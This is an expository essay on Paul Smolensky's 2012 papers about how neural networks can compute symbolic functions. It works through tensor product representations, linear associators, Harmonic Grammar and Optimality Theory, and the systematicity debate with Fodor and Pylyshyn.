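# Paul Smolensky's 2012 papers on how neural computation can realize symbolic functions

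## What question do the two papers ask?

Linguists and logicians use symbols to describe much of what the mind does. For example, they draw a sentence as a tree with words at the ends of its branches, and write an inference as a string of symbols. Neuroscientists describe the brain as cells whose activity rises and falls. In 2012, Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, published two papers on how both descriptions could be true of the same system. He argues that the mind computes functions that symbols describe well, but does so through a process that does not manipulate symbols.

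*Symbolic functions from neural computation*, the longer and more formal of the two papers, appeared on 28 July 2012 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. It was part of a theme issue on Turing's legacy, which Cooper and Abramsky (2012) introduced in *The foundations of computation, physics and mentality*. Most of the paper condenses the formal core of *The Harmonic Mind*, a two-volume book that Smolensky and the linguist Géraldine Legendre published in 2006, into numbered definitions and theorems. Smolensky adds some new results, including a theorem that relates the dissimilarity of two symbol structures to the distance between the vectors encoding them, and a section on then-ongoing research into getting discrete outputs from a continuous network. He says he uses an axiomatic style because the central notions of cognitive theory are so abstract that they need formal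 support "to escape crippling vagueness".

The other paper, *Subsymbolic Computation Theory for the Human Intuitive Processor* (2012), is an eleven-page paper in the proceedings of the Turing Centenary Conference, which was also the eighth Computability in Europe conference. Smolensky gave it as a plenary talk in Cambridge on 21 June 2012. Computability theorists study which functions a given kind of machine can compute. The Cambridge paper suits that audience because Smolensky leaves most of the psychology aside, defines a class of machines and starts to work out what they can do. He also wrote a companion essay, *Cognition: Discrete or continuous computation?* (2012), for a centenary volume on Turing. It has few formulas and is the best place to see how he reads Turing.

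### The clerk and the expert

When Turing wrote his 1936 paper on computable numbers, a "computer" was a person. He analysed such a person working on squared paper, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and whose next step depends on those symbols and on a current "state of mind". The Turing machine keeps only these features. It has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of symbols, which it scans one square at a time. The theory that grew from this gives an exact account of effective procedures, meaning whatever a clerk could calculate by following written instructions one after another, without insight. The clerk does this with a mental faculty that Smolensky calls the conscious rule interpreter.

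Most thinking is unlike the clerk's. People understand a spoken sentence without consulting a rule of grammar, and an expert geometer can reach a conclusion before being able to justify it. Smolensky uses the term "intuitive processor" for the processes behind perception, action, common sense and fluent language. He opens the Cambridge paper by asking which functions human intuition can compute, and soon makes the question more definite. If symbols can describe the important functions of the intuitive processor, and the processor can use only neural computation, which symbolic functions can it compute, and how should a scientist specify them?

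When a clerk turns a target's location into launch parameters for a rocket, the quantities handled at every step mean something in the problem, so the instructions operate on the same things the calculation is about. Smolensky writes in the companion essay that this kind of reduction "conflates meaning with mechanism". He traces this habit of thought to Turing, who "apparently" also had this kind of reduction in mind for simulating the human mind.

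The word "apparently" is needed because Turing wrote about the formal details of computation and about minds, but left almost no discussion of how the elements of one map onto the elements of the other. Smolensky concedes this in a footnote and disclaims any historical analysis. He claims only that Turing's work laid the foundations for the symbolic approach to the mind and is consistent with it. In the abstract of the Royal Society paper, he writes without qualification that Turing "assumed" that thought is computation over ideas. The essay's version is safer, though none of the theorems depends on the history.

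### What counts as neural computation

The networks consist of units, which are highly simplified neurons. Each unit has an activation value, which is a real number. The list of all the units' activation values is the activation vector, and in a network of n units it specifies a point in n-dimensional space. Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that determines whether the first unit raises or lowers the second unit's activation, and how strongly.

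Much of the later argument depends on linear transformations. A linear transformation turns one vector into another by making every output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. Transforming the sum of two vectors therefore gives the same result as transforming each and adding the results. A network in which one layer of units feeds straight into a second layer, with no further processing, performs a linear transformation in a single step. Smolensky calls this kind of network a linear associator.

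In the symbolic approach, the concept COFFEE is a symbol, and the system's knowledge about coffee consists of propositions that contain it. In Smolensky's approach, COFFEE is a whole vector of activations across a network's units, and changing the numbers can turn it into the vector for SCONE. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three units encode COFFEE as (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and SCONE as (0.1, 0.8, 0.4). The third unit has the same value in both, so 0.4 can't be interpreted by itself. In a distributed representation like this, each concept involves many units, each of which takes part in many concepts. Smolensky points out that such representations are also efficient, because n units that can each take v distinguishable values offer vⁿ patterns. Ten on–off units therefore allow 1,024 patterns, whereas a scheme with one unit per idea could represent only ten ideas.

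For the Cambridge audience Smolensky turns this picture into a definition of a class of automata, with four properties.

1. The tokens that the machine operates on are subsymbolic. They are activation values, and they relate many-to-many to the concepts of which a person can be conscious.
2. The tokens are real numbers, and a given automaton has a fixed number n of them. Its primitive operations include multiplication and exponentiation. They do not include checking whether two tokens are of the same type, or binding a value to a variable.
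3. The machine changes continuously through time. Differential equations take the place of algorithms, and all the activation values evolve at once.
4. The equations are quasi-linear: each unit adds up its inputs in a linear way and then passes the total through a function that may be non-linear.

The exclusions in the second property make the question hard. Ordinary programs for handling symbols constantly compare tokens and assign values to variables, but a subsymbolic automaton has to get the same results without having either operation as a primitive.

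The fourth property has an exact form. For unit k,

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = \sigma\big([W \cdot a]_k\big) - a_k$$

or, for all the units together, da/dt = σ(W·a) − a. Here a is the activation vector and W is the table of connection weights. The term [W·a]ₖ is the net input to unit k: multiply the activation of every unit by the weight of its connection to k, and add up the products. The function σ can keep activations within bounds. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The last term, −aₖ, pulls the activation back towards zero. The left-hand side is the speed at which the unit's activation is changing, so the unit comes to rest when aₖ equals σ of its net input.

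Suppose the three toy units hold the COFFEE pattern steady and feed a fourth unit through weights of 2, −1 and 1. The net input is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If the fourth unit starts at 0.2, its activation rises at an initial rate of 0.68 and levels off at 0.88. With the SCONE pattern, the net input is −0.2 and the same unit settles at about 0.45. The fourth unit's final activation thus differs between coffee and scones, though neither concept appears in the calculation. In a full network, every unit changes in this way while influencing the others.

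Smolensky allows subsymbolic models to use many other equations. He mainly needs the machine's states to form a vector space, so that they can be added and scaled.

Smolensky calls these ingredients neural because, he argues, brains can supply them. Many neurons together encode a concept, their activity varies continuously at the level of description that matters, and a neuron combines its inputs roughly linearly until it reaches limits on its activity. He admits that brain theory is far from settled and that real neurons are more complicated. But he argues that the extra complexity doesn't undermine the reduction, since a brain that can do more than the model requires can still do what the model requires. That is a fair argument, but it shows only that brains can supply the ingredients, not that they use them in the way the papers propose.

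### One system, three descriptions

Smolensky describes the mind/brain at three levels. At the symbolic level, a mental state is a structure such as the sentence "Frodo lives", with *Frodo* as subject and *lives* as predicate. At the vectorial level, the same state is a point in a vector space. This point is the sum of two vectors, one for "Frodo as subject" and one for "lives as predicate", each built by an operation called the tensor product. At the neural level, the state is a list of activation values, one per unit.

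The vectorial and neural levels are similar, but only the neural level requires a particular set of axes, one for each unit. A vector is a point, and mathematicians can prove things about points and linear transformations without choosing any axes. Once the neural level supplies them, the point becomes a list of activations and the transformation becomes a table of connection weights. The vectorial level is the middle level, and it serves as what Smolensky calls an "interlingua" between the discrete mathematics of symbols and the numerical activity of a network.

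With the levels in place he can separate two matters that the clerk's way of working runs together: specifying a function and computing it. To specify a function is to fix which output goes with which input. To say how a system computes it is to describe the steps in between. The companion essay has a good picture for this. Smolensky asks the reader to think of all the possible activation vectors of a two-unit network as a plane, with flags stuck in it here and there. The flag at point x bears the string *b*, the flag at y bears *ab*, and the flag at z bears *aab*. Now take the function that puts an *a* at the front of a string. A clerk would compute it by writing an *a*. The network applies a linear transformation that carries x to y and y to z. Anyone who reads the flags sees a perfectly exact symbolic function, but nothing in the network wrote a letter. (Strings of unlimited length need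 a space of infinitely many dimensions, although a finite description of the transformation is enough.)

In the Royal Society paper, Smolensky concludes that if the account is on the right track, the symbol-manipulating algorithms that traditional artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology looked for "do not exist", even though symbolic descriptions of the functions do. He also thinks that how the brain computes a function should influence how scientists specify it. This leads him to describe language with grammars that rate finished structures and pick the best, rather than with step-by-step rules.

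### Neither Newell nor McClelland

The symbolic paradigm treats intuition as unconscious manipulation of symbols according to rules. Its classic statement is *Physical symbol systems* (1980) by Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Newell defined a broad class of physically realizable systems that have and manipulate symbols, and hypothesized that their symbols include the ones people use every day. Rogers and McClelland (2014), who belong to the opposing camp, recall that a view of the mind as something like a Turing machine or a serial digital computer largely shaped cognitive psychology from the late 1950s through the 1970s.

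Geometry illustrates where Smolensky disagrees with the symbolic account. On that account, a beginner learns the textbook's rules, and practice makes those rules faster and unconscious, but the expert's mind still runs procedures over symbols for points, lines and triangles. Smolensky agrees that the beginner interprets rules but rejects the symbolic account of the expert.

Many connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, would go further and give up the symbolic level too. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) describe concepts, words, syllables and phonemes as "sometimes useful but sometimes misleading approximations" to what underlying processes produce. They point out that in ordinary speech "softly" has almost no *t*, "swiftly" has rather more of one, and "memory" has between two and three syllables. They mainly criticize a school that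 models thought as probabilistic choice among structured hypotheses, but they also object to Smolensky's programme. They cite *The Harmonic Mind* among theories that let a structure be more or less well-formed, and object that such theories generally still need a fixed stock of units whose well-formedness can vary by degree.

Smolensky answers in a footnote that most neural network research programmes "deny the validity of our symbolic level", and cites McClelland and colleagues as the example. "Deny" is a little strong for people who grant that symbolic units are sometimes useful. Both sides treat symbolic descriptions as approximations but disagree about how good they are. Smolensky's working hypothesis is that they are often good, which is why he calls his approach subsymbolic and not nonsymbolic. A theorem about which symbolic functions a network can compute is true of networks either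 way, but psychologists can learn little about the mind from it if the approximations are poor. Smolensky does not try to test the hypothesis across cognition as a whole in either 2012 paper, and his best evidence for it comes from the study of grammar.

Smolensky wants to know what restrictions follow for cognitive functions if neural networks of this kind have to compute them. He is not proposing that continuous computation can do more than a Turing machine, and says the work "seeks not to go beyond classical computability". Nor does his case rest on a contrast between analog and digital, since a digital computer can approximately simulate any of these networks. The symbols in the simulating program, however, would refer to things like "the fifth activation value" and never to CREAM.

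Smolensky also leaves out learning. Connectionists usually obtain a network's weights by training it on examples of inputs and outputs, and many regard this as the main attraction of the approach. Smolensky acknowledges in a footnote that learning is important, but his concern is "not learnability but computability". In his constructions, the theorist derives the weights from the symbolic function or grammar. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that a child could learn them from experience. For McClelland and colleagues, whether a child could do so is one of the first questions a theory of the mind has to answer.

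## How can a network compute a symbolic function without manipulating symbols?

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words in different positions. A computer program keeps track of the positions by assigning each word to a variable such as *subject*, but the networks that Smolensky defines have no primitive operation for doing that. If a network only added the vectors for the three words, it would get the same total for both sentences.

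Connectionists used to represent a symbol's position by giving each position its own units. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) discusses one example, NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input is a letter with three neighbours on each side, and each of the seven positions has a separate pool of units. The pools work like storage registers in a computer, so a *t* in one pool shares no units with a *t* in another. Smolensky wanted the positions to be patterns of activity too, spread over the same units as the letters or words that fill them.

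### Multiplying a symbol by its place

He first analyses a structure into pairs, each made up of a filler (such as a word) and its role (such as subject). The theorist chooses a vector for every filler and every role, multiplies each filler vector by its role vector, and adds up the results:

$$\psi(s) = \sum_{f/r} f \otimes r$$

Here ψ(s) is the vector for the structure s, and the sum runs over its filler–role pairs. The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second. If the filler vector has n numbers and the role vector has m, the result has nm numbers, one for each unit of the network.

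A small case shows how this works. Take two symbols, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), and two roles, r₀ = (1, 1) for the left branch of a tree and r₁ = (1, −1) for the right branch. With a row for each number of the filler and a column for each number of the role, the tree [A B] is

$$A \otimes r_0 + B \otimes r_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

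The same sum for [B A] has the rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). No single number in either table stands for A, for B, or for left or right. All four units take part in both pairs, and the zeros appear where the two contributions cancel. Yet changing the sign of the second column swaps the branches. It turns r₀ into r₁ and r₁ into r₀, so it works for any symbols.

Smolensky requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and requires the same of the filler vectors. If r₀ and r₁ were the same vector, [A B] and [B A] would have the same representation. With independent vectors, each sum represents only one structure, and a linear operation recovers the parts. For [A B], multiplying both numbers in each row by ½ and adding them gives (1, 1), which is A, the left branch. Using ½ and −½ instead gives (1, −1), which is B, the right branch.

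### Trees inside trees

Sentences need deeper structures, in which a branch may itself be a tree. Smolensky's example is the sound of the word "cab", as the tree [k [æ b]]. The vowel is the left child of the right child of the root, so he makes its role by multiplying the two simple roles, r₀ ⊗ r₁. The role of *b* is r₁ ⊗ r₁. The whole tree is then

$$k \otimes r_0 + æ \otimes r_0 \otimes r_1 + b \otimes r_1 \otimes r_1 = k \otimes r_0 + (æ \otimes r_0 + b \otimes r_1) \otimes r_1$$

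The bracket on the right is the vector for [æ b]. The same thing happens at every depth, so any tree with left branch p and right branch q has the vector

$$s = p \otimes r_0 + q \otimes r_1$$

Each depth has its own block of units, which keeps symbols at different depths from mixing.

In Theorem 2.2.5 of the Royal Society paper, Smolensky shows that linear transformations carry out the three basic operations on such trees. *Cons* builds a tree from two branches, and ex₀ and ex₁ extract the left and right branches. Building is linear because doubling p doubles every number in p ⊗ r₀, and the product of a sum of two vectors with r₀ is the sum of their separate products. Extraction is the weighted addition from the small example, applied to the last role in each product. It removes that role and leaves the rest unchanged, so the same operation extracts a single symbol or a clause of fifty words.

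The network must grow exponentially with the depth of the trees it represents, because the roles at depth d need 2ᵈ dimensions. If each symbol takes 50 numbers, the tenth level alone needs 51,200 units and the twentieth more than 52 million. Trees of unlimited depth need infinitely many. Smolensky compares the resulting space to Fock space, which physicists use for systems with a varying number of particles. In 1990 he pointed out that a network of fixed size can still hold structures of any size if it "saturates gracefully", with accuracy falling as they grow. But a finite space has a limited number of independent vectors, so the exact theorems don't cover all the trees that such a network can hold.

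### From a passive sentence to its meaning in one step

In the Cambridge paper, Smolensky calls a function on symbol structures, such as trees, linearly computable if some linear transformation maps the vector encoding each input to the vector encoding the function's output. A linear associator can compute any such function in a single step.

Smolensky proves in theorem 4.2.1 that linear transformations can realize every function in a large family he calls PC functions, for "primitives' closure". The family includes functions that replace each symbol with another wherever it occurs, or delete it, and any function made by combining these with *cons*, ex₀ and ex₁ in a finite chain. The proof is short because applying one linear transformation after another, or adding two together, gives another linear transformation.

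His example takes the passive sentence "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" to its meaning, admire(George Bush, few world leaders). The input is the tree  [[are admired] [by [George Bush]]]], and the function is

$$g(s) = cons(ex_1(ex_0(ex_1(s))),\; cons(ex_1(ex_1(ex_1(s))),\; ex_0(s)))$$

The first argument of the outer *cons* takes the right branch of the sentence, then the left branch of that, then the right branch of the result, and arrives at *admired*. The next chain of extractions finds *George Bush*, and ex₀(s) is *few world leaders*. The output is a tree with the verb first, then the agent, then the person or thing that undergoes the action. (The formula leaves *admired* as it is. Changing it to *admire* would be one of the symbol replacements that the family allows.)

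A conventional program would carry out these seven extractions and two constructions one after another. Smolensky replaces each operation with its matrix:

$$W_g = W_{cons0}W_{ex1}W_{ex0}W_{ex1} + W_{cons1}\big(W_{cons0}W_{ex1}W_{ex1}W_{ex1} + W_{cons1}W_{ex0}\big)$$

The theorist can multiply all this out before the network processes any sentence, to get a single matrix of connection weights. Multiplying the activations for the passive sentence by this matrix produces the activations for its meaning.

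Since a phrase of any length could replace *few world leaders*, the table has to be infinite. But Theorem 4.3.1 shows that the weight matrix for any PC function is the tensor product of an infinite identity matrix and a finite matrix, so it repeats a single finite block of weights without end. The finite block rearranges the top few levels of the tree, and everything below them moves with its internal structure intact.

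### Reversing a whole tree

A PC function rearranges the levels of a tree only down to a fixed depth. A function that Smolensky calls "reverse" has to swap the left and right children of every node, however deep the tree is, so it lies outside the family. Its usual definition is recursive: leave a single symbol alone, and for any larger tree, reverse both branches and put them back in the opposite order. Smolensky writes this definition as an equation for an unknown matrix P, in which P appears on both sides:

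$$P = \mathbf{1} \oplus W_{cons0}\,P\,W_{ex1} + W_{cons1}\,P\,W_{ex0}$$

The **1** covers single symbols, and ⊕ keeps their block of units separate from the rest. Swapping r₀ and r₁ everywhere they occur in a role solves the equation. In the small example, the role of a symbol two levels down consists of four numbers, and changing the signs of the second and third swaps r₀ and r₁ at both levels at once. The linear associator reverses the whole tree in one step, whereas a recursive program visits the nodes one by one.

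He then generalizes the method to any function that applies one linear operation to single symbols and another to combine the results from two branches. His solution is an infinite sum with a term for each depth, though it uses an operator that he doesn't have room to define. He says this work "begins to characterize" the linearly computable functions, and he doesn't give a complete list of them.

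### What one linear step cannot do

Some very simple functions are not on the list, such as one that outputs A when the two branches of a tree match and B when they differ. In the small example, [A A] has the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), and [B B] has the rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their sum is a table with 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which is also the sum of [A B] and [B A]. Since the two pairs of inputs have the same sum, a linear transformation must produce outputs with the same sum for both pairs. But the correct outputs add up to 2A for the first pair and 2B for the second. The problem arises with any choice of vectors, because both input sums always equal (A + B) ⊗ (r₀ + r₁). By the same reasoning, a linear associator can't output A only when both branches are A, so it can't compute "and" either.

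PC functions are limited because they process each filler–role pair separately. A linear associator can copy a tree onto both branches of a larger one, but it can't check whether a tree's two branches are identical.

This restriction affects the passive example too. In "John admires Mary", the left branch is the agent, while in "John is admired by Mary" it is the person admired. Replacing *John* with *Frodo* changes the input vector by the same amount in both sentences, (Frodo − John) ⊗ r₀. A linear associator's output must then also change by the same amount in both, although one sentence needs a new agent and the other needs a new person admired. So a single linear associator can't interpret both kinds of sentence if their trees have this form. Smolensky writes that the PC functions already include many of those that cognitive scientists think the mind computes, and that he is working on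 a larger class. He is right that the mapping for passives is one of these functions, but a listener also has to recognize which sentences are passive.

The Cambridge paper's definition of a subsymbolic automaton allows non-linear units, which remove the limit. Connectionists had long known that networks of simple threshold units can do everything a Turing machine needs. But a network that powerful could also work by imitating a conventional program step by step. The linear associator is less likely to be doing this, so it is the best place to test Smolensky's claim that a network can compute a symbolic function without manipulating symbols.

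### Do the constituents do any work?

Smolensky developed tensor product representations in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the mind's architecture is not connectionist at the cognitive level. They defend a view they call Classical, in which thoughts are like sentences in an inner language. A complex thought has parts that are themselves representations, and mental processes operate on those parts. Their main evidence is systematicity, such as the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This would be expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks might implement a Classical architecture, much as circuits implement a program, but they hold that the psychology would still be Classical.

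Smolensky hoped to explain systematicity without giving up structure or merely implementing a Classical system. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied that if the mental processes in his theory are not causally sensitive to the parts of a representation, he hasn't explained systematicity, and if they are, he has described an implementation of the Classical theory.

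The small example shows the causal half of this objection. When the four units hold 2, 0, 0 and 2, the pattern A ⊗ r₀ is not present by itself. The same numbers are also the sum of (2, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 2) ⊗ (0, 1), neither of which contains A or B. Fodor and McLaughlin's supporters conclude that the parts exist in the theorist's description and can't cause anything. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation defending a kind of language of thought in honeybees, argues that such activity patterns have no parts that are themselves representations. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, likewise expects complex symbols to have other symbols as literal parts. Lormand thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's own argument fails but that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample.

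Smolensky answers that the structure is real even though its parts are not side by side. Once the filler and role vectors are fixed, only one structure fits a given vector. In the Royal Society paper, he accepts that meaningful elements "are not objects of computational manipulation", so what his critics regard as a defect is part of his theory. The philosopher Marcello Guarini defends him along these lines in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, placing meaning at one level of the system and mechanism at a lower one. Fodor was not persuaded. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), he describes the theory as one in which vectors "encode Classical trees", and he states in the subtitle that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work.

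Whether A counts as a cause depends on the definition. A is not a cause if a cause must be a separate physical item, but it is one if changing it would change the outcome. Replacing A with a third symbol C changes the input by (C − A) ⊗ r₀, and the output changes accordingly. Experimenters generally use this second definition when they alter one thing and watch another, and under it the objection is much weaker. Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, argues that constituents can have causal efficacy in both kinds of architecture.

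The complaint about systematicity is harder to answer. Fodor and McLaughlin want systematicity to follow from the architecture as a matter of natural law. Tensor products provide a vector for [B A] whenever they provide one for [A B], as long as the symbols combine freely with the roles. But the vectors for the two trees are linearly independent, so a theorist can choose weights that make a linear associator process "John loves Mary" correctly and "Mary loves John" incorrectly. The matrices for rearranging trees never do this, because they treat all symbols alike, but Smolensky has to assume that the mind uses such matrices.

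But Classical systems have the same problem, because a programmer could write a rule that applies only when John is the subject. Hadley argues that in one sense neither architecture makes systematicity a law of nature, and that in another sense Classical systems do, but so do some connectionist systems. That seems right. Both theories have structured representations that make systematic behaviour possible, but neither explains by itself why the mind's rules are general. Learning might explain this if trained networks come to use tensor products without being designed to, as McCoy (2025) hypothesizes.

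### Is the weight matrix a compressed program?

Smolensky writes in the Royal Society paper that "there is no algorithm over symbols" that describes how input becomes output. But he obtains the weights for the passive sentence by writing a symbolic program and replacing each operation with its matrix. Twenty years earlier, he had described symbolic computation as "a higher-level virtual machine" that networks realize. In computing, software simulates a virtual machine, which runs its programs step by step. If the phrase applies literally, the network does run an algorithm over symbols.

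Multiplying the matrices together, however, removes the intermediate steps. A conventional program for the passive sentence begins by extracting [[are admired] [by [George Bush]]], but the network never produces a separate vector for that phrase. Different programs can also produce the same matrix. For instance, reversing a tree twice gives the same matrix as leaving it alone, so nobody could tell from the weights which program the theorist had in mind. If an algorithm is a sequence of operations with intermediate results, Smolensky is right about the linear associator.

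Another kind of symbolic procedure, though, has only one step, which moves every symbol from its old place to its new one at once. PC functions treat each filler–role pair separately, so this procedure matches what the matrix does to each pair. Whether it also describes what happens inside the network depends on the encoding. If the vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), r₀ = (1, 0) and r₁ = (0, 1), each unit stands for one symbol in one place. When the network swaps the branches, the unit for "A on the left" passes its activation to the unit for "A on the right", so the network is clearly moving symbols. In the earlier encoding, the network performs the same swap by changing the sign of one column, and no unit's activity amounts to moving A or B.

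Apart from a change of scale, the two networks carry out the same linear transformation along different axes, and theorems 4.2.1 and 4.3.1 hold for both. The theorems alone therefore can't show that a system computes without manipulating symbols. That conclusion also requires the encoding to be distributed, and whether the brain's encoding is distributed is an empirical question. Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, think the difference between local and distributed encoding matters little to their argument.

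As long as the activations encode whole trees without error, the one-step symbolic procedure predicts every output of the network, so we can't tell from the outputs whether the network manipulates symbols. The two accounts differ when the activations don't encode a tree. The average of [A B] and [B A], for example, has 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which represents half an A and half a B on each branch. The network can process that state like any other, but a procedure defined only on trees can't take it as input. Such states are very important in Smolensky's account of grammar, where a network has to reconcile conflicting demands.

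## How can a network that seeks its best state compute a grammar?

A linear associator processes each filler–role pair separately, so it can't take account of how two parts of a sentence fit together. Grammar depends on this fit, as when the subject *Frodo* requires "lives" rather than "live". Smolensky therefore computes grammar with networks whose units influence one another repeatedly until their activations stop changing.

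He also defines a grammar differently. Linguists have often written grammars as rewrite rules. The rule S → A B allows S to be replaced with A followed by B, and a string is grammatical if some series of replacements produces it. A Harmonic Grammar instead gives every structure a number, its Harmony, and counts the structures with the highest Harmony as grammatical. In the Cambridge paper, Smolensky calls this a move "from grammars as generators to grammars as evaluators". The order of construction no longer matters, which suits a network whose units all change at once.

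### Scoring a tree two symbols at a time

Smolensky converts rewrite rules into scores. Each symbol in a tree subtracts 3 points, and each parent–child pair that a rule permits adds 2, one for the parent and one for the child. A symbol in the middle of a tree has one parent and two children, so its score is zero if the rules permit all three pairs and negative otherwise.

Suppose a grammar's only rule is S → A B, where A and B are words. The tree with S above A and B has three symbols and two legal pairs, so it scores −9 + 4 = −5. It falls short of zero because S has no parent and the words have no children. Smolensky mentions in a footnote that the full analysis treats the root and the end nodes specially. One way to do this is to subtract only 2 points for S at the root and only 1 for each word. The correct tree then scores −4 + 4 = 0. If A and B are in the wrong order, neither pair is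 legal and the score is −4.

If we add a second rule, S → C D, the tree with S above A and D also scores 0, because one rule permits A as a left child of S and the other permits D as a right child. The scheme evaluates two symbols at a time, so it can't penalize a tree for combining children from different rules. The theorist first has to rewrite the grammar into what Smolensky calls Harmonic Normal Form, giving each rule its own parent symbol, for instance S₁ → A B and S₂ → C D. Either parent symbol is allowed at the root. The tree with S₁ above A and D then scores −4 + 2 = −2.

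Each connection in these networks joins only two units, so the network can't score three symbols together, which would also solve the problem. If s is the vector for a tree and W is the table of weights, the network computes the tree's score as ½ s·Ws. For each pair of units, it multiplies the two activations by the weight between them, then adds up the results. To penalize "Frodo live", the theorist adds a term to W that lowers the score whenever s contains both a singular subject and a plural verb.

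In theorem 5.1.2, Smolensky states that a Harmonic Grammar based on pairs can specify any language that rewrite rules can generate, including those that need the full power of a Turing machine. But scoring a finished tree is much easier than finding one. A tree with twenty symbols has nineteen parent–child pairs to check, whereas a listener who hears ten words could group them into 4,862 different binary trees, even before labelling the nodes. For the most powerful rewrite grammars, no algorithm can decide for every string whether a legal derivation exists, although one can check any given derivation. The theorem therefore leaves open how a network could compute the language.

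### Rain in Italian and English

Harmonic Grammar led Smolensky and the linguist Alan Prince to Optimality Theory, which they first presented in 1991. The two propose that all languages share the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. Prince and Smolensky stressed in *Science* in 1997 that different rankings of a few simple constraints can produce strikingly different patterns.

Italians say *piove*, literally "rains", where English speakers say "it rains". Smolensky explains the difference with two conflicting constraints, following an analysis by Jane Grimshaw and Vieri Samek-Lodovici. The first requires every sentence to have a subject, which *piove* lacks. The second requires every word to contribute to the meaning, and "it" doesn't. The second constraint ranks higher in Italian, which gives *piove*, and the first ranks higher in English, which gives "it rains".

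English speakers still obey the lower-ranked constraint when they can. They don't say "it rains it", because the second "it" adds another meaningless word without satisfying any higher-ranked constraint.

To implement Optimality Theory in a network, Smolensky has to turn the ranking of constraints into numerical weights. If no candidate violates any constraint more than nine times, three constraints can have weights of 1, 10 and 100. Nine violations of each of the two lower constraints then add up to 9 + 90 = 99, which is less than one violation of the top constraint. The candidate with the smallest total is therefore always the winner under the ranking. Theorem 5.1.5 is based on this idea. A tenth violation of the lowest constraint would produce a tie, so the theorem requires a limit on the number of violations. Longer sentences can contain more violations, so a given set of weights works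 only up to some length.

A network doesn't have to use weights like these. With weights of 1, 2 and 2.5, violations of the two weaker constraints together outweigh a violation of the strongest, so the grammar no longer follows a strict ranking. In the Cambridge paper, Smolensky describes strict ranking as an empirical discovery about human languages. The success of Optimality Theory in linguistics is good evidence that grammars express preferences about outputs, but weaker evidence that a network of this kind computes those grammars, because nothing about the network explains why the weights should be so far apart.

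### Dissimilarity as distance

Linguists call the two constraints on subjects and meaningless words markedness constraints. They measure how good an output is in itself. Nothing in a grammar with only these constraints would favor expressing one meaning over another, so a grammar also needs faithfulness constraints, which penalize differences between output and input. In the rain example, a top-ranked faithfulness constraint requires the verb to be *piove* or "rains".

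Smolensky counts such differences by listing the relations that hold within each structure. If the input is the string CAB and the output is AB, one letter is missing. If the format also records each letter's position from the left, none of the three positional facts about CAB (C is first, A is second, B is third) is true of AB. By this measure, CA is much closer to CAB than AB is, because C and A keep their positions.

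Experiments can help show which relations the mind uses. Some people with brain damage insert letters from earlier words when they spell a list of words. Simon Fischer-Baum found that these letters tend to keep their positions relative to the right edge of the word as well as the left, so Smolensky concludes that the mental format must record both positions.

In theorem 3.2.3 he relates these counts to geometry. Faithfulness Harmony is minus the weighted number of differences, and he proves that

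$$H_R(\iota, s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \iota - s \rVert^2 + \kappa(\iota)$$

On the left, ι is the input structure and s is the output. On the right, they stand for the corresponding vectors, and the double bars give the length of the difference between them. The term κ(ι) depends only on the input, so it doesn't affect which output is best.

The proof mostly uses Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose every difference carries a penalty of 1 point and the format records only which letters occur. Smolensky makes all the filler vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and gives the role vector a length of √2. Each letter then contributes a vector whose squared length is 2. Dropping C from CAB changes the squared distance by 2, and half of that is the 1-point penalty. Replacing B with T removes one letter and inserts another, so the squared distance is 4 and the penalty is 2. If deletions and insertions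 have different penalties, κ(ι) and a rescaling of the input vector compensate for the difference.

Requiring vectors to be perpendicular is stronger than requiring them to be linearly independent, which was enough for building and taking apart trees. If each letter is a single filler, B is then exactly as far from P as from O. To make B and P closer, a theorist has to add relations that they share, such as the way the lips form both sounds.

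### Climbing to the best state

The network's total Harmony combines markedness and faithfulness. For linear units it is

$$H(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \cdot Ws + s \cdot \iota - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s \rVert^2$$

The first term is markedness, which depends on the weights inside the network. The other two terms are faithfulness, since expanding the squared distance above gives these terms plus a constant that depends on the input (theorem 5.3.3). Other parts of the mind supply ι as input to the units, and ι pulls the state towards the structure they specify.

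Activation then spreads according to ds/dt = Ws + ι − s. If the weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from each unit to another equals the weight back, the right-hand side is the direction in which Harmony increases fastest. Harmony therefore changes at a rate equal to the squared length of ds/dt, which can't be negative. In theorem 5.3.4, Smolensky states the result for non-linear units too. If the weights are symmetric and Harmony has an upper limit, Harmony never falls, and the network settles at a local maximum, where no small change in activation would raise it.

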